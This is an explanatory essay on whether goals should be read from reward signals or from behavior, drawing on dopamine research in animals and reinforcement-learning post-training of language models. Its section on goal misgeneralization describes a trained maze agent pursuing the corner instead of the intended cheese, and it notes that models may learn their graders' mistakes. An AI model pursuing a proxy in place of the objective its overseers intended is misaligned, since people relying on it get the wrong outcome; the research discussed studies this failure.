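# Ascribing Goals from Reward Signals and from Behavior, in Brains and in Trained AI Systems

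## Reward signals, goals and two ways of ascribing them

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. The learner acts and receives a number, called the reward, which the learning process uses to make that action more or less likely. Computer scientists build systems that learn this way, from game-playing programs to language models, and many neuroscientists think that parts of the mammalian brain learn similarly. Since reward shapes behavior in both cases, people often say that the resulting system wants reward, or wants whatever earned it. Others hold that a system's goal can be inferred only from its behavior, regardless of its training.

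Suppose a mouse in a maze hears a sound and soon afterwards finds cheese in the top right corner. After enough repetitions, it runs to that corner as soon as it hears the sound. It seems natural to say that the mouse wants something, but there are at least three candidates for what it wants. The *signal* is the event in the mouse's brain, probably involving the chemical dopamine, that makes the mouse more or less likely to repeat what it has just done. The *trigger* is whatever sets off the signal, in this case cheese. The *learned target* is whatever the mouse has learned to pursue, which might be the cheese, the corner where it has always found the cheese, or conceivably the signal itself. Nobody can tell which it is by watching the mouse in the original maze, because running to the corner leads to all three.

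### What reward does to a learner

A few terms from reinforcement learning help describe what happens inside the mouse. Its *policy* is its mapping from situations to actions. *Reward* is immediate, while *value* is the total future reward the learner can expect from a state or an action, usually with later reward counting for less. Haas illustrates the difference with coffee in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind. Drinking the coffee may be rewarding and grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but grinding has a high value because it leads to drinking the coffee.

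The learner has to estimate values from experience, and it does so by correcting its own forecasts. The *reward prediction error* is the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward expected before. One common method, temporal-difference learning, computes it at every step:

error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, V(now) is the estimated value of the state the learner is leaving, V(next) is the estimate for the state it is entering, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. The learner adds some fraction of the error to V(now). Haas borrows a comparison with weather forecasts. If Monday's forecast gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday and Tuesday's gives 60%, a forecaster can lower Monday's estimate without waiting for Saturday.

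*Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses a mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese as its worked example. Suppose that cheese gives r = 1, γ is 0.9, all values start at 0, and the learner adds half of each error. The trial ends with the cheese, so V(next) is 0.

- On the first trial the error is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1, and the value of the sound rises from 0 to 0.5.
- On the second trial the error is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the value of the sound rises to 0.75.
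- After many trials the value of the sound is close to 1, and the cheese produces almost no error.

If the experimenter now withholds the cheese, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and the value of the sound falls. If instead a light comes on before the sound, the step from light to sound gives an error of 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, so the light gains value from the sound before any cheese arrives.

This arithmetic makes it ambiguous to say that the mouse wants its reward signal, because the signal could be r or the prediction error, and the two differ as soon as the mouse has learned anything. Midbrain dopamine neurons sit in two small clusters, but their axons branch so widely (a single one in a rat makes roughly 500,000 contacts) that they can broadcast to large areas of the brain at once. Their brief bursts and pauses appear to follow the prediction error and not the reward itself. If so, a well-trained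 mouse gets most of its dopamine burst from the sound and very little from the cheese.

The word "reward" is also ambiguous. De Font-Reaulx points out that people use it both for what updates the learner's estimates and for what the agent is trying to achieve. In the standard mathematics, one number plays both roles. It is an open question whether one thing plays both roles in an animal, and philosophers who base theories of desire on reward learning disagree about it.

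It is also less clear where the number comes from in an animal. A machine's designer chooses the reward to communicate what the machine should achieve, but nobody chooses the mouse's reward in this way. Haas discusses a paradox raised by the neuroscientists Juechems and Summerfield: the taste of an apple reaches the brain as one more sensation, with no score attached, so the animal must somehow assign the reward itself. The formal picture tends to hide this step. Lecture slides by Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, place the computation of reward in the agent's environment because the agent cannot change it arbitrarily. Under that convention, part of the mouse's brain counts as part of its environment.

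### How a language model meets a grader

Language models receive reward signals only after pretraining. In pretraining, engineers adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it better predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. For Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, the training material included public information from the internet, public and private datasets and synthetic data, according to the system card *claude fable 5*. Pretraining does not score the model for achieving anything in the world.

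Post-training follows, and *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides it into two kinds and describes a rapid shift towards mixing them. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and a grader scores them. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that draws a prompt, samples some answers from the model, gives each answer a number, and adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the language model. The grader may be a short program that compares a mathematical answer with the known one, or it may be another language model.

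In their formulation, training maximizes the average, over prompts x and answers y, of

r(x, y)/c − D(policy, reference)

where c is a constant and D measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of the model it started as. So even the training objective is not reward alone. Part of it holds the model near its old habits.

The starting point also matters in a simpler way, because reward can strengthen a behavior only when the learner produces it. Clay and colleagues rewarded models only for producing one particular film quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably, after some 40 steps without progress. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. They also found that reinforcement learning can teach a model behavior it almost never produced before, if near misses earn partial credit through a sufficiently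 informative and correct score.

The grader also does not have to be very accurate. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical, legal and finance tasks, using various language models as graders. The graders that agreed most with an expensive reference judge were not consistently the best for training, and two methods of choosing a cheap grader gave results that averaged 1 to 3 points below those of the best one. This suggests that what a trained model becomes good at can differ somewhat from what its grader scores. It is weak evidence about goals, though, because a benchmark score does not show whether a model has also learned its grader's particular mistakes.

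### Reading the goal from the reward or from the behavior

One way to ascribe a goal is to find what the learning process treats as reward and call that the goal. Neuroscientists who model dopamine with reinforcement learning have stated as a general principle that reinforcement signals define an agent's goals. For a machine, the reward is written in the code, so nobody has to infer it. The reward also helps explain why the behavior arose. However, "what the learning process treats as reward" could mean either the signal, such as a number, or what triggers it, such as cheese.

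The other way is to ignore the training and watch what the system does, preferably in many different situations. If it reliably brings about some result, and finds a new route when the old one is blocked, then that result is its goal.

The two ways of ascribing goals give different answers if the cheese is moved to the bottom left and the mouse, on hearing the sound, runs to the empty top right corner. Someone who infers the goal from the reward will say that the mouse still wants cheese (or dopamine) and has made a mistake, while someone who infers it from behavior will say that the mouse wanted the corner and reached it.

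Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran this test on an artificial neural network. They trained it in simulated mazes with the cheese always in the upper right corner, then put the cheese in random places. The network went to the corner instead of the cheese. They describe the cheese as the intended objective and the corner as the behavioral objective of the learned policy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the idea of such a task to the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger in 2019.

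I doubt that this settles the matter for behavior.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a network from the same project that was trained with the cheese always in the top right 5 × 5 block of squares. In some mazes the network went to the cheese, and in others it passed the cheese and went to the top right corner. Depending on the maze, its behavior would have supported ascribing to it the goal of reaching the cheese or the goal of reaching the corner. The network may also have had no goal at all. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) distinguishes goals from habits, which may not be rational, and a tendency to move up and to the right could be a habit.

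It is also hard to ascribe a goal from the reward in this case. While the cheese stayed in the corner, a reward for reaching the cheese and a reward for reaching the corner would have given the same values on every run. The reward was defined in the code by the cheese, so the two would have differed if anyone had moved the cheese during training. Nobody did, so the network was never trained on a case where they differed.

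Clay and colleagues discuss an earlier finding that random rewards can improve the mathematics scores of one family of language models. Their explanation is that a model that already tends to answer correctly will have its correct answers rewarded more often, simply because it gives more of them, provided that the training prompts are narrow enough. With random rewards on a broad range of prompts, the model gets worse. The improved model's goal could not be inferred from its reward, because the reward was random.

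### The reward hypothesis

The reward reading often rests on a more general idea, the *reward hypothesis*, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. In their slides, Sutton and Barto give a more guarded answer to whether such a number is an adequate notion of a goal: "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible".

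The word "goal" is part of the difficulty. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) notes that researchers in the field use it both for maximizing total reward and for concrete accomplishments such as grasping a spoon. Murphy (2024) says in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes.

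In one sense, it is true but nearly uninformative that an animal's behavior maximizes a reward. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) observe in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that if the goal is just to follow some fixed policy, one can always write a suitable reward by giving +1 for the action the policy prescribes and −1 for any other. A mouse that runs to the empty corner and a mouse that walks in circles both maximize rewards of this kind. Such a reward only restates the behavior and adds no information about what the mouse wants.

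Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work with a more demanding meaning. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles over histories, and prove that a reward depending only on the latest experience can capture those preferences exactly when they satisfy five axioms:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is at least as good as the other. Indifference is allowed, having no view is not.
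- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: anyone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between apple and chocolate to the same flip between banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same experience in front of two histories scales the strength of preference between them by a fixed discount, and changes nothing else.

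When all five hold, the worth u of an experience t followed by a history h is u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), which has the same form as r + γV(next) in the temporal-difference rule.

These axioms restrict which goals a reward function can express. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, call the reward hypothesis the third dogma, meaning an assumption the field takes for granted. They object that anyone who writes down a reward function accepts the axioms, often without noticing. Completeness rules out values that can't be compared, which some philosophers think is true of happiness and justice, and independence rules out some ordinary attitudes to risk. Abel and his colleagues want researchers to stay open to other ways of expressing goals, though they do not reject the hypothesis.

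Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, make this argument for living things, using the example of an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a survival budget. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the budget is 1 unit of average risk. A bold trip brings 10 crumbs at risk 2, a timid trip brings 4 crumbs at risk 1, and staying in the nest brings nothing at no risk. The animal prefers the timid trip because the bold one is over budget. But if each trip is mixed half and half with staying in the nest, the bold mixture averages 5 crumbs at risk 1 and the timid mixture averages 2 crumbs at risk 0.5. Both are within budget, so the preference reverses, which violates independence. The argument depends on a hard limit on average risk. If risk merely subtracted from the value of food at a constant rate,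 a single number would be enough to represent the animal's preferences. Hamidi and Deacon also argue that completeness fails because evolution does not rank grass against grasshoppers, but that seems to be more about evolution than about any individual animal's preferences.

Abel and Ho argue that even when a reward function exists, a reward value such as "7" means nothing until someone connects it to preferences over behavior. Different reward functions can also favor the same behavior, so behavior alone does not determine a unique reward function.

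All of this concerns what a reward function can express, which is different from what an agent wants. Bowling and colleagues distinguish preferences that belong to the agent from those that belong to a designer who sends the agent a learning signal. In both cases, their theorem derives a reward from preferences. It does not show that a learner trained on a reward acquires the matching preferences. Langosco and colleagues, for example, wanted their agent to reach the cheese and used a reward that expressed this preference, but the network they trained went to the corner instead.

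## What dopamine signals: prediction error and its rivals

Researchers can't look up an animal's reward in code, so to find out what its learning process treats as reward, they have to record from its brain. They have mostly recorded from dopamine neurons. For about thirty years, the leading theory has been that these neurons signal reward prediction errors. The evidence for this theory is strong, at least for some dopamine neurons, but it has serious rivals. The theories differ in how much a burst of dopamine would reveal about the animal's goals.

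### Recordings from monkeys

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, reviewed recordings from single dopamine neurons in alert monkeys. In one task a small light came on, and a monkey that then touched a lever got a drop of fruit juice. The neurons' response depended on what the monkey had come to expect:

- Before the monkey had learned the task, the juice came as a surprise, and most of the neurons fired a short burst just after it.
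- After several days of training, they fired the burst when the light came on and did not respond to the juice.
- When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fell well below their usual firing rate at the moment when the juice would have come.

The dip is hard to explain without some kind of prediction. It came more than a second after the light, when nothing was happening, so the neurons' activity must have depended on when the juice was due. Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons showed these kinds of responses. A small piece of apple and a drop of juice produced much the same burst, while a puff of air to the hand or salt water in the mouth produced none. New and startling things also activated the neurons, though usually only the first few times.

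Temporal-difference learning produces the same shift from juice to light. Suppose a light is followed by a short wait and then juice worth 1. As in the mouse and cheese example, all values start at 0 and the learner adds half of each error, but future reward is not discounted (γ = 1). The light comes at unpredictable times, so the value of the time before it stays at 0.

| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the wait begins | Error when the juice is due |
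|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After many trials, juice withheld | 1 | 0 | −1 |

On the first trial, only the juice is better than expected, and it raises the value of the wait to 0.5. On the second trial, the start of the wait is therefore better than expected, which raises the value of the light to 0.25. By the third trial, the error occurs when the light comes on. The last two rows match the results from trained monkeys.

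According to the theory, the monkey maximizes total reward, and the prediction error is only a means of learning how to get it. The error cannot be what the monkey maximizes, because a fully expected drop of juice produces no error. If the monkey maximized error, it would have no reason to prefer ten drops of juice to none when it fully expected either outcome, since the error would be zero in both cases.

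Seeking reward and seeking positive prediction errors are easy to confuse because at any given moment they favor the same action. If the monkey's predictions stay fixed, the action with the largest positive error also has the highest expected future reward, and Schultz and colleagues suggest that an animal could choose well by repeating actions that coincide with a rise in dopamine. But as the monkey learns, its predictions improve and the errors shrink, so it could keep them high only by staying in places where it never learned what to expect.

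The error is also a single number, so it carries no information about what was better than expected. Schultz and colleagues point out that an animal that learned only from this signal might approach food when it was thirsty. They conclude that other parts of the brain probably track which reward is which. Someone with only the dopamine recording could not tell whether the monkey was working for apple or for juice.

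### Replacing the reward with dopamine

Recordings alone do not show that the bursts cause learning. One test uses an effect called blocking. A rat that has learned that a light predicts food will learn almost nothing about a sound that later accompanies the light, supposedly because the food no longer produces an error. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes an experiment in which Steinberg and colleagues stimulated rats' dopamine neurons in this situation to supply the missing error artificially. The rats then learned about the added cue.

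Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, went further and removed the natural reward from the trials. In five mice, they used a virus to make dopamine neurons on one side of the brain sensitive to light. They also implanted an optical fiber in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum (a large structure deep in the brain) to which many of these neurons send their axons. Light through the fiber made the axons release dopamine, and the team adjusted the light for each mouse to match the effect of a drop of water. The mice then smelled one of two odors on each trial. Stimulation followed one odor on 75% of its trials, and nothing followed the other. Three control mice, whose neurons lacked the light-sensitive protein, had the same training.

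During training, the five mice developed all the signs of a prediction error. Dopamine rose at the odor that preceded stimulation, dipped when the stimulation failed to come, and responded less to predictable stimulation. The control mice showed none of this. The effects were small, though. The rise and the dip were each about 5% of the response to an unexpected drop of water. Campbell and colleagues think that their stimulation may have been too weak and local, or that a natural reward involves something that the stimulation lacked.

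They also looked for the circuit that does the subtraction. Some neurons in the nucleus accumbens carry a dopamine receptor called D1. With training, these neurons responded more and more to the odor that preceded stimulation, but they did not respond to the dopamine itself, so their activity resembled a learned value rather than a reward. The team then stimulated D1 neurons directly in mice that had not had this training. The dopamine neurons' firing rose briefly when the D1 activity began, settled somewhat below its usual rate while that activity held steady, and dropped when it stopped.

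This is roughly what we would expect if the circuit computes γV(next) − V(now), with the D1 activity as V. This difference jumps when V rises and drops when V falls. When V stays at 1 and γ is 0.9, it is −0.1, which fits the slight depression during steady stimulation. In other mice, trained with real water, the team silenced this part of the striatum with a drug. The dopamine response to expected water then increased greatly, but the response to unexpected water did not, as if the expectation had gone.

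Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reports that Kauê Costa, a psychologist who did not take part in the experiment, would still like to see evidence that the stimulation changes what the mice choose. The mice moved their faces more after the odor that preceded stimulation, as animals do when they anticipate something, but the dopamine changes also appeared in mice whose movements did not detectably change. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how the brain computes a prediction error, but much weaker evidence about what the mice wanted.

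### Looking back from the reward

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argue that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens does not signal prediction errors. In their model, ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), the learner waits for a meaningful event, such as a reward, instead of keeping a running forecast. It then looks back in memory for cues that came before the event more often than chance would explain, and converts what it finds into a prediction.

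Suppose a light comes on 20 times in an hour and juice arrives 10 times, always after a light. Looking back, the learner finds that a light preceded 100% of the juice deliveries. To find how often juice follows the light, the learner multiplies this by the ratio of juice deliveries to lights, 10/20, and gets 50%. On this account, a burst of dopamine marks an event as one whose cause is worth learning, and its resemblance to a prediction error in most experiments is incidental.

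Jeong and colleagues devised eleven tests for which the two theories predict different results. In the simplest, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, on average every 12 seconds. The dopamine response grew in every mouse as it received more drops. If dopamine is a prediction error, the response should have been largest for the earliest drops, which the mice had no reason to expect, and should then have shrunk a little. The mice licked vigorously from the first drop, so they apparently did not have to learn that sugar was good.

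In another test, a sound that had predicted sugar stopped predicting it. The mice stopped licking in anticipation, but the sound kept producing a dopamine response well after that. The team also lengthened the delay between sound and sugar from 3 to 9 seconds, and the mice soon licked later. A more distant reward should be worth less, but the dopamine response to the sound did not fall significantly.

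The usual reply is that these results refute only one version of temporal-difference learning. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, surveys the debate in *Reconstructing dopamine’s link to reward* and reports that Joe Paton and his colleagues repeated the tests and found that prediction-error models could explain most of the data.

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, also argued against a purely backward-looking account. They taught mice that an odor led to water 75% of the time. Some mice then got extra water without warning, while others got the same extra water after a new odor. The original odor was equally likely to have preceded a given drop of water in both groups, so a measure based only on that probability should not distinguish them. But only the mice with unannounced water licked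 less after the original odor, and their dopamine response to it also fell more.

Temporal-difference learning can explain this through the value of the time between trials. The error at the odor is the odor's value minus the value of the wait before it. If unannounced water raises the value of the wait from 0.1 to 0.3, the error at an odor worth 0.7 falls from 0.6 to 0.4 (again without discounting). If a new odor announces the extra water, most of the added value can go to that odor, and the wait gains less. This explanation depends on the version of the theory, though. Qian and colleagues found that a version with no value for the time between trials predicts no change in either group, while a version in which the mouse times the whole task perfectly predicts a fall in both.

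This flexibility is the main complaint in *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, an essay in The Transmitter from the laboratory behind ANCCR. Researchers can choose how to divide an animal's experience into states, and the essay argues that with enough freedom to do so, no experiment could count against the prediction-error theory. The complaint seems fair, but ANCCR has a similar problem. If one cue predicts reward 90% of the time and another 10%, dopamine dips much more when the reward is withheld after the first cue than after the second. *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, an essay in The Transmitter by a defender of the older theory, argues that prediction errors explain this directly, whereas ANCCR needs extra, untested assumptions.

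Supporters of ANCCR also dispute the evidence from the experiment with extra water. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* suggests that the mice came to treat the two odors as alike because both led to water. If so, all the water signaled by an odor would still have followed a familiar kind of cue, which could have protected the original association.

*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for looking back. Mice with ten minutes between trials learned that a tone predicted sugar after about 9 pairings. Mice with one minute between trials needed about 94, so both groups took roughly the same total time. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after about 4 trials in the first group and 36 in the second. A model in which each reward sets off the learning explains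 why the learning rate should be proportional to the time between rewards. The standard temporal-difference theory doesn't explain this, although one could fit a temporal-difference model to each group by giving it a different learning rate.

It is probably too early to choose between the theories. The circuit that Campbell and colleagues found looks very much like it computes temporal differences, but Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed the ANCCR model, told Mesa that the finding does not entirely rule it out.

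### Dopamine ramps

A different problem for the prediction-error theory emerged in 2013, when researchers found that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens can climb steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. Under the simplest form of the theory, this ramp should become flat after enough runs, because an error late in the approach raises the value of the position just before it, which should make the same error smaller on the next run.

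Some researchers concluded that this dopamine reflects value, or the animal's motivation, rather than a prediction error. A virtual reality experiment described in The Transmitter makes that less likely. Experimenters suddenly moved mice closer to a reward or farther from it. Dopamine rose briefly after a jump forward and fell briefly after a jump backward, much as a signal of change in value should. A signal of value itself should have moved to a new level and stayed there.

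Prediction errors can also produce a ramp in a simple way. Dudhabhate and Costa note that if the animal's estimate of value climbs more and more steeply near the goal, the difference in estimated value between one position and the next grows too. This makes the ramps consistent with the theory, but it does not explain why they appear and disappear.

A dual-process account tries to explain that as well. It supposes that the brain has two estimates of value. *Cached* values, stored in the striatum, change slowly through trial and error. *Inferred* values come from something like a map, and they can change as soon as the animal discovers where the reward is. The brain uses the inferred values to train the cached ones, with this error:

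error = r + γ × (mix of inferred and cached value of the next position) − cached value of the present position

Suppose a mouse has just found a reward of 1 at the end of a track. Its inferred values are right, but its cached values are still 0. With γ at 0.9, the inferred values three, two and one steps from the reward are 0.73, 0.81 and 0.90. If inferred and cached values are mixed half and half, the errors ramp up from 0.33 to 0.36 to 0.41 as the mouse enters those positions. After long training, the cached values match the inferred ones and the errors disappear.

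Real ramps seem to behave like this. In mice that ran back and forth between rewards at the two ends of a track, the ramps appeared within a few runs, faded over many sessions, and returned when the rewards changed. In simulations, combining the two estimates this way also produces faster learning than ordinary temporal-difference learning. But the simulations are given the map and always weight the two estimates equally. The account also needs a route by which inferred values reach the dopamine neurons without passing through the striatum, probably from the frontal cortex. A good test would be to silence this route, which the account predicts would abolish the ramps.

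### Errors about actions

These disputes mostly concern dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, where signals that look like reward prediction errors are clearest. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, compared dopamine there with dopamine in the tail of the striatum, farther back in the brain. Their mice heard a burst of tones and had to go to one side if the tones were mainly low and to the other if they were mainly high. Correct choices earned a reward.

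In the tail of the striatum, dopamine rose when a mouse moved toward the side opposite the recording site, and hardly responded to the reward. The response to movement shrank as the mice learned the task, even after the team allowed for changes in speed and turning, so it was not simply a movement signal. When the team replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the same movement produced a larger response again. Rewards that were bigger or smaller than expected did not significantly change the dopamine response.

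Greenstreet and colleagues interpret this as an *action prediction error*, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted that action. If a mouse goes left on half of the trials with a certain sound, going left gives an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Once it goes left 95% of the time, the error is only 0.05. The calculation does not include reward, so learning from this error only makes the animal more likely to repeat what it did before.

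To test this, the team stimulated dopamine release in the tail as mice chose a side. Over a session, the mice became more likely to make the same choice when they heard that kind of sound. The stimulation did not push them to that side on the same trial, and it had no effect if it came with the outcome instead of the choice. The mice also did not seek out or avoid a place where they received it. In a separate test with a free choice between two ports, stimulation in the tail produced no preference, while stimulation in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, drew the mice to the port where they received it.

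A system that only repeats past choices cannot learn a task like this, because it would start by repeating random ones. The team's computer model therefore pairs it with a second system that learns from reward. As the second system's choices improve, the first copies and stabilizes them, and the two together learn faster than the reward system alone. The results in mice fit the model fairly well. Switching off neurons in the tail made little difference early in training but consistently affected choices once the mice were right more than about 65% of the time.

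Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the tail of the striatum responds to threats such as air puffs, and have proposed that it signals errors in predicting threat. Greenstreet and colleagues saw responses to threats too, in the same mice. They suggest that two sets of dopamine neurons may reach the area. If so, dopamine would carry more than one signal even in this one region.

### Reading a goal from the signal

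If the temporal-difference theory is right, dopamine can provide some evidence of what an animal values, but only if the experimenter controls what the animal expects. The bursts that follow different unexpected rewards can be compared, but the absence of a burst after an expected reward is little evidence of how much the animal values it. Even then, the burst reflects a value that the brain has already assigned to the reward. As Nathaniel Daw, a neuroscientist at Princeton, told Mesa, it is still unclear how the brain assigns that value.

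Under ANCCR, dopamine provides less evidence about an animal's goals. A burst at a sound would show that the sound is worth explaining, perhaps because it was once linked with sugar, and the mice that had stopped licking still had such bursts. On the dual-process account, a ramp partly measures how far the cached values lag behind the inferred ones, so a fading ramp may mean that the mouse has finished learning rather than lost interest in the reward.

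Action prediction errors separate reinforcement from value more clearly. Dopamine can strengthen a mouse's tendency to turn left without the mouse valuing the turn or anything it finds there. Such models also predict that a well-practiced habit will persist after the animal stops valuing the outcome, though Greenstreet and colleagues did not test this in their mice.

Some evidence suggests that dopamine can drive learning without adding value, even when no action is involved. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, experimenters stimulated dopamine neurons while rats learned which events followed which. The rats learned to associate the cues before the stimulation with what came next, but the cues did not become valuable to them. This is hard to reconcile with the value-like activity that Campbell and colleagues found in mice, although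 the experiments used different animals and tasks. At least in some cases, what dopamine reinforces can differ from what the animal values, and only further behavioral tests could show which of the two an experimenter has found.

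## Wanting, liking and learning as separate functions

A monkey that has learned to touch a lever for juice expects the juice, reaches for it, and presumably enjoys it. These usually happen together, so people tend to treat them as one process called reward. The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argue that they are separate functions with partly separate brain mechanisms, and that dopamine mainly serves the one that makes the monkey reach. If so, a burst of dopamine could mean that an animal is attracted to something it does not enjoy.

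*Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) distinguishes liking, wanting and learning. *Liking* is the pleasure reaction to a reward. *Wanting*, or *incentive salience*, is what makes a reward or its cue draw attention and prompt approach. *Learning* includes simple associations, such as that a light predicts juice, and more explicit knowledge.

Berridge usually puts "liking" and "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish reactions that an experimenter can measure from conscious feelings (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015, *Pleasure systems in the brain*). Even people can have the reaction without the feeling, since they sometimes react to pleasant stimuli too brief for them to notice.

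### Rats that liked sugar but would not eat

Researchers measure liking by facial reactions to tastes. Newborns relax their faces and lick their lips when they taste something sweet. Rats stick out their tongues rhythmically and lick their lips at sweet tastes, and gape and shake their heads at bitter ones. An experimenter can put the liquid directly into a rat's mouth, so the measure does not depend on whether the rat would have sought it out.

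Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, used this measure to test the popular idea that dopamine produces pleasure. They injected rats' brains with a toxin that destroyed up to 99% of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and the rest of the striatum. Rats with this damage ignore food and starve unless they are artificially fed, although they can still walk, chew and swallow. If they had stopped eating because food no longer gave them pleasure, they should have reacted less to sugar.

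The dopamine-depleted rats reacted normally to sugar and bitter quinine. They also learned normally to show disgust at a taste that had come before nausea. Diazepam, a sedative that makes normal rats react more positively to tastes, had its usual effect on them. Liking and at least one kind of learning had therefore survived the loss of dopamine, although the rats no longer pursued food.

This is good evidence that dopamine is not necessary for pleasure. It is narrower evidence about learning, because the rats only had to learn that a taste had become bad. Other experiments, such as the one in which stimulating dopamine neurons overcame blocking, show that dopamine can cause rats to learn about cues.

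More dopamine can also increase wanting without increasing liking. Holton and Berridge (2013), in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*, describe an experiment by Cindy Wyvell in which rats learned to press a lever for sugar and separately learned that a sound meant free sugar. Wyvell then injected amphetamine, which increases dopamine release, into the brains of some of the rats and tested their lever pressing without giving sugar. When there was no sound, the rats with amphetamine pressed no more than the others. Both groups pressed more when the sound came on, but the rats with amphetamine pressed over 50% more than the others, and this effect ended when the sound stopped. The rats with amphetamine showed no extra pleasure when they tasted sugar.

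Learning does not easily explain this, since the rats had no new experience to learn from. If amphetamine had made them expect better sugar, they should also have pressed more during the silence.

Liking seems to depend on smaller areas, which Berridge and Kringelbach call hedonic hotspots. Opioid drugs injected into one of these spots in the nucleus accumbens can increase a rat's pleasure reactions to sugar by more than 200%, while the same drugs injected a little farther back can halve them.

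### A cue for something disgusting

If wanting is separate from learning, an animal should be able to want something it has only ever known as bad. Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested this on twelve rats in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (this Robinson is Mike Robinson, a different psychologist). When one metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, a salt solution about three times as strong as seawater flowed into the rat's mouth. A lever on another wall signaled sugar water, and a third signaled nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect on what the rats received. The rats soon learned to nibble the sugar lever and back away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

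After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that imitate a severe lack of sodium, a state they had never experienced. The next day, the levers appeared but no liquid followed. The first time the salt lever came out, the rats went to it and sniffed and nibbled it. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third one. Most of them also licked their lips as if tasting something good. They didn't taste the salt again until later that day, and this time they liked it. When their sodium had returned to normal, the salt lever lost much of its attraction.

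A record of past rewards does not predict this. Suppose a taste of the salt solution is worth −1. A temporal-difference learner that stores one value for each cue will give the salt lever a value close to −1. The rat has no experience with the lever while it becomes short of sodium overnight, so in the morning the lever's value is still −1 and the rat should back away. The test itself could not have made the lever attractive either. When no salt follows the lever, the error is 0 − (−1) = 1, which raises the lever's value toward 0 but never above it, so at best the rats should have slowly become indifferent.

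Robinson and Berridge explain the result with an equation from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009):

pull of the cue = (r + log κ) + γV(next)

Here r is the value the animal has learned, and κ represents its current bodily state. If the state is the same as in training, κ is 1, log κ is 0, and the pull is just the learned value. To use invented numbers, suppose r is −1, nothing else of value follows, and a lack of sodium raises κ to 20. Since log 20 is about 3, the pull rises from −1 to about 2.

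The equation describes the change, but it doesn't explain why κ rose for the salt lever and not for the other two. To single out the salt lever, the rat must remember that this lever predicts a salty taste, separately from how good or bad the taste used to be. Robinson and Berridge accept this and argue that the brain combines a memory of the sensation with the body's present need.

Reinforcement learning can accommodate this too if reward depends on the body. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* adds a term that tracks how far the animal is from its normal internal balance, so the reward from the same salt can differ from day to day. Recordings of dopamine neurons support such a term. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, the neurons' activity fell below its usual level when rats in a normal state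 tasted salt. When the rats lacked sodium, the same taste produced larger peaks than sugar had.

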